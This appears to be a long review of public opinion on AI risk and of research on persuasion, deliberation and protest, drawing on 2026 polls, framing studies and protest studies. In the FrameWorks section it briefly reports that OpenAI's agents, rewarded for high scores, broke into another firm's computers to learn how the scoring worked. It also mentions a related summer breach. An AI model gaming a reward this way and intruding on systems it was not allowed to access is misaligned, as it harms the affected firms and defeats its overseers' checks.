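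Pew's latest survey ended two weeks before the breach, so for the summer of 2026 we have to use a different question, whether AI was moving too fast, which four pollsters asked Americans that year. Fox News asked about the use of AI in *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked for Pew whether AI was advancing too quickly, as did YouGov (2026). The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked about the development of AI.

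| Poll | When | Who answered | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | About 60% |
| Pew, from Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | Adults | 71% |
| AP-NORC, from Fortune | Published 8 October | Adults | 64% |

The breach and the September warnings came between the last two rows, but there is no evidence here that they raised the total. The comparison is rough because Pew let people answer that they were not sure, and 16% did. Such differences could obscure a moderate change in either direction.

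The parties may have moved apart beneath that total. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought so. Questions about catastrophe show a similar contrast. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of 1,004 registered voters, ending on 2 March, in which 58% of Republicans and 52% of all voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. In October, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which reports a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. The pollsters asked different questions, so this is only a hint. But it would make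 sense if Republicans had become more relaxed after their president called the warnings a hoax, because party leaders influence how people interpret a shocking event.

AI products probably did the most to shape public understanding of AI risk. They made AI real to people in 2023, and the fear of losing work to them has kept concern rising among the young. Insiders probably had the second-largest influence. Others made the same argument, but insiders made it respectable, and most of what the public knows about the breach comes from the companies and the testers they let in. Campaigners had supplied the ideas and the demands years earlier, and they wrote the letters that insiders signed. The breach came too late to explain the public's concern. Its main effect may have been to give people who were already uneasy a concrete example that legislators could hold hearings about.

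### Thinking AI risky, wanting rules, and caring

A movement needs to know whether people think AI is dangerous, whether they want rules, and whether AI matters to them when they vote. Polls on one of these questions are often cited as evidence about another.

Most Americans think AI is risky. In the October poll for ABC and the *Post*, 57% called it bad for society. In November, an NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. People rated familiar dangers highest.

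| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of people saw a high risk of extinction, which is a lot, and roughly as many saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. But more than twice as many worried about hacking, which had been in the news all summer. Half the public also said that AI was good for them personally. Someone can find a chatbot useful at work and think it is ruining the country without being confused, but they may not want to give it up.

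Small changes in a question can change these figures a lot. Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, NBC asked 1,000 registered voters about their feelings towards AI, and 26% were positive and 46% negative, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In April Fox asked 1,001 registered voters for their opinion of AI, and 43% were favourable and 54% unfavourable, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. The 17-point gap in positive answers comes from the questions rather than a change in opinion. NBC's scale has a neutral point, and 28% of its voters were neither positive nor negative, while Fox's question left only 3% undecided. Many of the people in the middle evidently lean towards liking AI when made to choose, which a campaigner quoting only the NBC poll would miss.

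More people support rules on AI than are alarmed by it. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half did of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Most Republicans and most Democrats supported government action on human control and jobs.

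Human control is hard to disagree with in the abstract, and the AP-NORC question mentioned no tradeoff. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, which did include one, 77% of 2,123 adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). The alternative was to develop AI fast and risk mistakes, as The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports. But someone could want companies to be careful and still oppose a law requiring them to be.

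Advocates have commissioned polls too, and these deserve more caution because the sponsor chooses the questions. The Future of Life Institute found that 69% of likely voters would prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. Earlier, in July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, paid YouGov to survey 1,001 voters and reported that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Independent pollsters have since found majorities of a similar size, so the sponsored results do not seem to come entirely from the choice of questions.

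Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt it will do so well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Pew figures cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* show that in 2024, 58% were worried about too little regulation and 21% about too much. Neither party has much of the public's trust on the issue. When NBC asked voters which party handles AI better, 20% chose the Republicans, 19% the Democrats and 33% neither. This distrust could lead people to join a movement, or convince them that joining one is pointless.

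There is much weaker evidence that the public treats AI as a priority. Just before the midterms, AP-NORC found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI among people's concerns (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Gallup telephoned 1,057 registered voters between 1 and 19 October and asked how important various issues were to their vote. The economy, health care and the war in Iran led the list (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). Half called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of health care (UA.News, *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*). Gallup also asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In September, the month of Amodei's essay, 31% named an economic problem (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*).

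Voters said much the same in November. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Yet more than half of voters said in a different exit poll that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

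Both results can be true, because a voter can call six issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. If everybody ranked AI second, a large share of voters could call it a major factor while none named it the most important. Such an issue can still hurt a candidate, especially if the two parties disagree about it, but a legislator who has to choose will deal with prices first.

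The question about data centres also measures a mixture of concerns. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed having a data centre near them, while those who think it will help were more open to one. But its polling earlier in the year had traced much of the scepticism to data centres' effects on the environment and local resources. Some people may therefore oppose data centres because they fear AI, while others may have turned against AI because they object to data centres.

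### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what kind of regulation people want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Because it is easy to find majority support for almost any rule that sounds sensible, they showed each person pairs of invented proposals and asked them to pick one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the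 rules were national or international. The choices show how much each feature matters to people.

Across the seven countries, a proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as those for the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weakest in India, where it was modest, and China, where the result leaned towards safety but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

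Yet when asked simply whether AI requires regulation, people in China agreed as strongly as people in Britain and the United States, and more strongly than people in the other four countries. They seem to want rules but to be unsure whether those rules should favour safety over growth. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may place more weight on growth because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development. People in China may also answer questions about government policy cautiously, and a survey company's panel there is unlikely to include many poor villagers.

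The findings on international rules give less support to the treaties Hibbard wanted and to MIRI's draft treaty, which starts with the United States and China. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. The American and Chinese publics, whose governments would have to sign first, are therefore the least eager for a treaty. Many of them might still accept one, because even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated each proposal separately.

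Specialists and the public may also want different things. Respondents who combined high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety less strongly than other respondents. If governments leave AI to people like these, the rules may favour innovation more than most citizens would like. But the experiment covered uses of finished machines, in workplaces, policing and war, and not whether governments should decide what developers train a machine to pursue.

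## What teaching the public about a technology does to opinion

Hibbard's plan assumes that people who learn more about intelligent machines will want governments to regulate the machines. Most people already say they want rules, so teaching would have to make them care more or want stricter rules, and the change would have to last until they vote.

### The deficit model

By the 1980s, scientists and governments worried that the public was losing faith in science and that research budgets would suffer. Surveys then showed that most Europeans and Americans knew few textbook facts about science. Many scientists concluded that people opposed technologies such as nuclear power out of ignorance and would accept them once they understood them. Critics called this the deficit model because it attributes opposition to a lack of knowledge. Hibbard also saw lack of knowledge as the obstacle to the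 public response he wanted, but he expected understanding to make people demand control of a technology rather than welcome it.

Later surveys supported the critics. Martin and Tait found in 1992 that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to hold strong views, some for it and some against. Evans and Durant found in 1995 that British people who knew more science were more supportive of science in general but less supportive of research on human embryos. Knowledge seemed to make opinions firmer without determining whether they were favorable. Other researchers argued that trust in scientists, companies and regulators affected opinion more than knowledge did.

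*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys tested people's knowledge with true-or-false statements, such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", and asked for their opinions of science or of a particular technology. Among people of the same age, sex and education, those whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average were, on average, 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. If both scores follow a bell curve, somebody who knows more than 84% of the population would be more favourable than about 53% of it.

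The effect varied with the subject, and for science in general it was 0.14. General scientific knowledge made almost no difference to opinions of genetically modified food, and people who had more of it were very slightly less favourable to environmental science. People who knew more about biology had a better opinion of modified food (about 0.07, adding up the study's estimates), which suggests that lessons work best when they concern the technology in question. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a global survey from 2018 and found that people who knew more about science viewed it more favourably in all but one of 144 countries.

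These results should discourage Hibbard mainly because the effect is small. Its direction matters less, since a person can like a technology and still want the government to inspect it. The surveys also don't show whether learning changed anyone's mind, because people who already like science may read more about it.

### When balanced information divides people

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let researchers study public opinion as it first formed. Polls found that few Americans knew much about it, and that those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, so some observers expected support to grow as awareness spread. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues tested this expectation in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008). They gave some of their 1,862 American subjects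 balanced information about the technology, gave the others none, and compared the two groups' opinions.

About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing of nanotechnology before the study, yet 90% had an opinion on its risks and benefits from the outset, according to a research brief by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009). After receiving balanced information, people with egalitarian or communitarian values, who tend to blame industry for inequality and pollution, tended to conclude that the risks were greater, while those who favoured commerce tended to conclude the opposite. People who favoured commerce were also more likely to have known about nanotechnology already, because people who are keen on technology hear about new kinds first. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that pollsters who thought familiarity made people feel safe had "been confusing cause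 with effect".

A study that measures only the average can miss such a split. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has two camps of equal size, and half of each camp supports a technology. After the council sends everyone a leaflet, support rises to 75% in one camp and falls to 25% in the other. The total is still 500, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the leaflet had no effect.

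A school course that gave equal time to the benefits and dangers of AI might divide its students in this way. They would be less likely to divide over whether to regulate AI at all, because support for regulation is already so high. But they could still divide over how strict the rules should be, which matters a great deal for a proposal as demanding as Hibbard's.

### What better-informed people want from AI

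People who know more about AI seem to support regulating it more. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries and counted them as knowledgeable if they got three quiz questions right. The answers were face recognition, deepfakes and the company Anthropic. The knowledgeable respondents agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation, even after allowing for education, income and how risky they thought AI was. This is the best support here for Hibbard's assumption, but someone who follows technology news could pass the quiz without knowing that developers choose what a machine learns to pursue.

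A German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), found a much weaker connection. It analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The study used a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help to predict which others. For example, someone's interest in AI may predict whether they look for information about it, which predicts whether they have heard of the Act. The researchers used the network to estimate what share of the variation in one answer each of the others explains. The shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.

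| What people told the interviewer | Share of variation in having heard of the EU's rules | Share of variation in wanting legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| How interested they were in AI | 70.0% | 0.5% |
| How well informed they felt | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| How they intended to vote | 26.6% | 13.4% |
| Whether they had recently come across AI in the media | 4.7% | 12.3% |
| Whether the EU's rules were too strict or not strict enough | 0.1% | 32.9% |

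Of the people very strongly interested in AI, 40% had heard of the law, compared with 7% of those with no interest. But interest in AI was almost unrelated to whether people wanted legal requirements, partly because 90% of the whole sample wanted them, which left little variation to explain.

Respondents disagreed more about strictness. Among those who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Among those most interested in AI, 51% saw it as an opportunity, compared with 21% of the least interested. A campaign that makes people curious about AI may therefore make them more enthusiastic about it, while one that explains how developers could lose control may increase demand for stricter rules. The network cannot confirm this, because it shows which answers go together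 and the researchers ruled out some directions of influence in advance.

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025 that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. The German optimists don't necessarily contradict this finding, because being interested in AI is different from understanding it. Explaining how a chatbot works could make some customers less enthusiastic about it, but customers who give up a product may have no opinion about regulating it.

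### Warnings of extinction

Researchers have to assign information at random to measure its effect on opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this with 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except in the second experiment, which also included British people. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between the groups that read them.

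Hoes and Gilardi tested a common complaint among AI-ethics researchers that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons in the study. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

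| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
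| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average change of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where those who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. People remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

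Warnings about extinction therefore do not seem to distract readers from present harms such as biased hiring software, since people can worry about both at once. They may still distract politicians and editors, whom the experiments did not cover. A Senate committee that spends a day on extinction, for example, cannot spend that day on hiring software.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Soares presented the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin raised objections. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about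 the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Hibbard would be glad to see that newcomers changed their estimates most. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction, and their estimates were already high before Soares spoke. The poll had no comparison group, and even in an anonymous poll, people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk.

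Neither pair of researchers questioned people again later, so we don't know how long the effects lasted. The studies also provide little evidence about salience. In their first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on beliefs about risk. At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but respondents did not have to choose between AI and other concerns, such as the cost of living.

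### Which warnings people say would move them

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages about AI only with each other. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025 their team showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person judged 15 sets drawn from 18 messages on six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

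Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The 1983 television film *The Day After* did stir up the public about nuclear war, but many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities, and the rest had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

The test only ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show that even the best one would get anybody to act. People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the danger with politics. Search data are stronger evidence and come closer than anything else in these studies to showing a change in salience. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction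 statement of 2023 and the summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides after long conversations with chatbots.

A campaign that follows the advice to talk about jobs and children will attract people who want protection from layoffs and manipulative chatbots. Organisers who want rules on design would still have to persuade those people that these problems start with what developers reward.

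### Talking as if nobody could stop it

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit, studies how framing, the choice of which side of an issue to emphasise, affects public thinking. In an opinion piece for The Contrarian in late 2026, one of its team leaders argued that supporters of regulation often undermine themselves by describing AI as unstoppable. Senator Chris Van Hollen, for example, had compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream. According to the institute, Americans tend to imagine either a technological paradise or an unavoidable apocalypse, and in both cases they see little point in asking for rules. It advises speakers to explain that people make these products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that legislators can restrain the industry.

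The claim is plausible. Sam Altman's case for starting OpenAI rested partly on his belief that almost certainly nobody could stop AI. But the article gives no experimental results to show how much the wording matters. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving people the same warning with two different endings, one saying that Congress cannot keep up with AI and the other that Congress once faced a similar problem with cars.

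MIRI's slogan, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", predicts a disaster only if somebody builds the technology, and MIRI wants governments to prevent that. The slogan therefore does not quite make the mistake that FrameWorks describes, but a frightened listener may still hear only "everyone dies".

FrameWorks also wants people to stop describing AI systems as if they had human emotions and motives. It reasons that people who see OpenAI's agents as villains will want to catch and punish the agents, when they should be examining the company. Campaigners for design rules can't follow this advice fully, because they have to explain what a machine learns to pursue. But they can still mention the company's role, for example by saying that OpenAI rewarded its agents for high scores, and the agents broke into another firm's computers to learn how the scoring worked.

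### The parties move apart

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on the left and right were equally likely to support regulating AI. But they measured ideology by opinions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which are a poor guide to whom Americans trust about computers. They also ran the survey in December 2025, before Donald Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax.

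The gap between American Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast appears to have grown from about five points in May 2026 to about 25 in October, though the polls used different wording.

News of the summer's break-ins reached everybody, but people may have interpreted it according to their values, as the subjects of Kahan's experiment did with nanotechnology. Alternatively, Republicans may have followed their president. If values are responsible, organisers should look for warnings that suit conservative values, such as those about weapons of mass destruction, which Trippenbach and colleagues found appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. If Republicans are following their leaders, organisers will gain more from finding a different messenger, such as Steve Bannon, than from changing their message.

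German voters were less divided in 2023. Cremaschi and colleagues found that 94% of those on the left and 88% of those on the right supported legal requirements. But voting intention accounted for 21% of the variation in support among Germans who saw AI as at least partly a risk, compared with 13% in the whole sample. Politics evidently still influences the views of people who worry about AI.

Majorities in both American parties want the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differ more over how dangerous AI is, and a Republican legislator whose voters see little danger can vote against a strict bill with little political risk.

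### Giving people time to deliberate

Deliberative methods give people more time and better information than they get from a headline, and bring them together with others who don't share their politics. For a citizens' assembly, organisers send invitations by lottery, pick a cross-section of the population from those who accept, and usually pay them to attend for several days. Members question experts who disagree with one another, talk in small groups with a moderator, and vote on recommendations. A citizens' jury does the same with perhaps 12 to 24 people. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, a larger random sample answers the same questions before and after the discussion so researchers can measure how opinion changes.

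In early 2019, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, and health researchers in Manchester convened two 18-person juries on AI, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The office was working with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, on guidance about how organisations should explain decisions they make with AI. Over five days, the jurors heard from expert witnesses and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which minor offenders to send for rehabilitation. For each use, they had to choose among three systems, and the more accurate a system was, the less its decisions could be explained.

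The jurors preferred accuracy for the two medical uses, but thought an explanation at least as important for decisions about jobs and offenders. An applicant who knows why a company rejected her can improve her next application or challenge the decision, whereas a stroke patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right. The office and the institute published guidance in May 2020 that advises organisations to consider the setting and the stakes when deciding what to explain, but it creates no new legal duty.

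The juries support Hibbard's belief that ordinary people can understand a technical choice well enough to judge it. They give less support to his assumption about which way people will lean, because after five days of learning the jurors were content to let doctors use a machine that nobody could fully explain. The officials were also unusually receptive, since they had already decided to write guidance and wanted to know what to put in it. The rest of the country learnt nothing from the exercise, so officials could have ignored a verdict they disliked without losing votes.

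## Whether public pressure changes policy: the general evidence

In April 2019 the British campaign group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and a bridge in central London for eleven days. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in June Britain adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. The law might have passed even without the protests, because ministers had asked their official climate advisers to study such a target in October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch.

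Movements tend to grow when opinion is already moving, and the news that brings people onto the streets may also lead legislators to write a bill, so a law that follows a protest might have passed without it. Protests can also seem less effective than they are. People often protest because they are losing, so a movement that saved half of a doomed bill could look like a failure. Hibbard's plan depends on public pressure producing laws, and a list of laws that followed protests cannot show that the pressure produced them.

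### Quiet politics

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, tested an idea much like Hibbard's claim that lobbyists usually win on issues the public ignores. His main finding, stated in the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, was that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Culpepper's main case was the hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, yet the public rarely pays attention to the rules that govern them. In the mid-1990s friendly banks and companies held large blocks of shares in big French and German firms, which made hostile bids very difficult. French managers began to sell those blocks in the late 1990s and left their companies open to takeover, while German managers kept more of their defences. Culpepper argues that organised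 managers, not political parties, determined what happened in each country, because they lobbied better than anyone else and legislators deferred to them.

Culpepper contrasts this with the "noisy politics" of executive pay. Voters who have never heard of a takeover statute may have firm views about a chief executive's bonus. In 2005, for instance, Germany made listed companies publish each executive's pay after many had refused to follow a voluntary code.

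Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their lobbying and to legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. If that holds for AI, the $100 million behind Leading the Future may matter less than most legislators' inability to judge a training method without asking a developer.

The theory rests on evidence from a handful of countries. Its account of cause and effect is also uncertain, because politicians may take up an issue, and so make it noisy, when they see that business is already weak or divided on it. Culpepper returned to the subject a decade later, when populist parties had made politics louder, and concluded in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that business had changed but quiet politics was still thriving. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to the same collection, adds that no policy area is quiet by nature, because people make an issue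 salient or keep it dull. The provisions on children and chatbots in an AI bill could therefore be noisy while its definition of an "operation" stays quiet.

### Whose preferences predict policy

A well-known study of the United States seems to show that the public has even less influence on policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also scored how many powerful interest groups supported or opposed it.

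"Testing Theories of American Politics" found that the views of average citizens made almost no difference to policy after accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups. A proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few average citizens supported it or nearly all did. When support among the rich rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from about 18% to 45%. The American system also resists change of any kind, and proposals that 80% of the public favoured were adopted only about 43% of the time. This is a reason for caution about relying on polls in which eight in ten Americans want AI under human control.

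Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. When both favour a proposal and it passes, it is hard to tell whose support counted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien recounted the data in 2017 and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a gap far too small to suggest oligarchy. However, the recount treats a split of 51% to 49% like one of 80% to 20%, so it could miss a larger advantage where the two groups disagree strongly. And if ordinary people get what they want mainly because richer people happen to want it too, they have little influence of their own.

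For a movement, the estimates for interest groups matter more. Gilens and Page's estimate for mass-based groups, such as unions and associations of retired people, was positive, statistically significant and a little over half as large as the one for business groups, although they wrote in their summary that mass-based groups have "little or no independent influence". Organised citizens seem to have had some influence even where unorganised opinion had none. The study also combined issues that voters were vocal about with issues they had never heard of, so it cannot show whether the public has more influence when it is paying attention.

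### Rain on Tax Day

*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses bad weather to measure the effects of protests by the Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Researchers can't send protesters to towns at random, but bad weather keeps people away from rallies for reasons unrelated to politics.

The Tea Party held its first big national rallies on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. The date was fixed in advance, so organisers could not schedule around the weather. Madestam and colleagues compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. They also adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain in April, because places where it often rains may differ politically from dry ones. The two groups had voted much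 alike in 2006 and 2008, so later differences between them should come from the rain, which should matter mainly because it shrank the rallies.

| Outcome | Average | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents at the 2009 rallies | 0.16% | +0.082 points |
| Share of residents at the 2010 rallies | 0.07% | +0.065 points |
| People who strongly supported the Tea Party, October 2010 | 12% | +5.7 points |
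| Republican votes for the House in 2010, as a share of residents | 15.0% | +1.04 points |
| Democratic votes for the House in 2010, as a share of residents | 12.8% | No clear difference |

By these estimates, rain in a county of 100,000 people kept 82 of them away from the rally and reduced the Republican vote by 1,040 a year and a half later. Using unrounded figures, Madestam and colleagues estimate that the Republicans lost 12.6 votes for each missing protester, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21.

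Members of Congress changed their behaviour as well. The American Conservative Union, a lobby group, scored representatives on 24 votes in 2010. Representatives whose districts had stayed dry cast about one more conservative vote than those from wet districts. Democrats from dry districts were about nine percentage points more likely to retire before the election.

Madestam and colleagues think the Tea Party rallies worked by introducing people to one another. Counties where the rallies stayed dry had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers the following year, and these people raised money, held meetings and talked to their neighbours. The study found no sign that the effect on incumbents faded, which is hard to explain if protests work by showing politicians what voters already think. Rain does not change voters' views, so politicians who misjudged those views from a small, wet crowd would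 have corrected the mistake from later polls.

These results call for caution because a single storm covers many counties, so 2,758 counties provide much less evidence than 2,758 independent trials would. To see how often chance alone would produce such results, the researchers reran the analysis with the rainfall from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. For the Republican share of the vote, 9% of these days produced a larger effect, in either direction, than the actual rainfall did. Only 3% did when the researchers combined all their outcomes, which makes the overall pattern more convincing than the result on votes alone.

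The method also assumes that rain affected later politics only by reducing attendance. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, doubts this assumption in general, because scholars have used weather to study the effects of many different things, and each is another route by which rain might affect an outcome. Mellon reviewed 289 studies, listed 194 such routes, and found that plausible side effects are often large enough to overturn published results.

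In the Tea Party's case, the obvious side effects of rain work through the rallies. Rain may have dampened the mood of those who came, or put off reporters. Local newspapers in dry areas did print about one more article on the Tea Party that week. The figure of 12.6 votes per protester may therefore include the effects of mood and publicity. The rallies would still have mattered, but an organiser could not count on another 12.6 votes for each extra protester.

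### Why some protests matter and others vanish

The Tea Party's rallies were peaceful. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compares peaceful and violent protest, using black-led demonstrations in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. To study violence, Wasow also used rainfall, which kept some people indoors during the unrest that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. He estimates that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans that year, and probably gave Richard Nixon the presidency.

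Wasow traces the difference to news coverage. Civil rights leaders often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York for the evening broadcast, and they chose Selma, Alabama, partly because nearby Montgomery had television stations. Reporters wrote about rights when police attacked peaceful marchers, and about order when protesters started the violence. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. By August 1967, about 41% named crime, riots or similar problems of public order.

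Violence does not always backfire. Wasow cites a study by Enos, Kaufman and Sands in which a violent protest in Los Angeles brought out voters who supported more spending on schools. In an article on Wasow's research, Blei reports that Enos, a political scientist, has also warned against drawing lessons from the 1960s. Racial tension was near its peak for the century at that time, and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

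Recent American protests mostly seem to have changed very little. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) identified 14 large waves of protest, on subjects such as guns, climate and immigration, from a record of about 110,000 protests between 2017 and 2022. They compared Twitter activity, Google searches and surveys of several hundred thousand people before and after each wave began, and between places with more and less protest. Online interest jumped, then returned to normal within two weeks. In most cases, policy views and voting intentions did not change.

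The exception was Black Lives Matter in 2020, after a police officer killed George Floyd. Opinions on racial discrimination shifted and the Democrats gained votes, though Gethin and Pons warn that these results depend somewhat on the method. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* describes another study of those protests, which found that opinion first moved against the protesters but had swung towards them by November. Size does not explain the exception, because the Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the March for Our Lives against gun violence were all larger. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, a revised version of Gethin and Pons's paper, also examines legislation and finds that only the Floyd protests led to more of it. Gethin and Pons take this as a sign that protests that break the rules achieve more than orderly ones. They found backlash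 only where protests turned violent.

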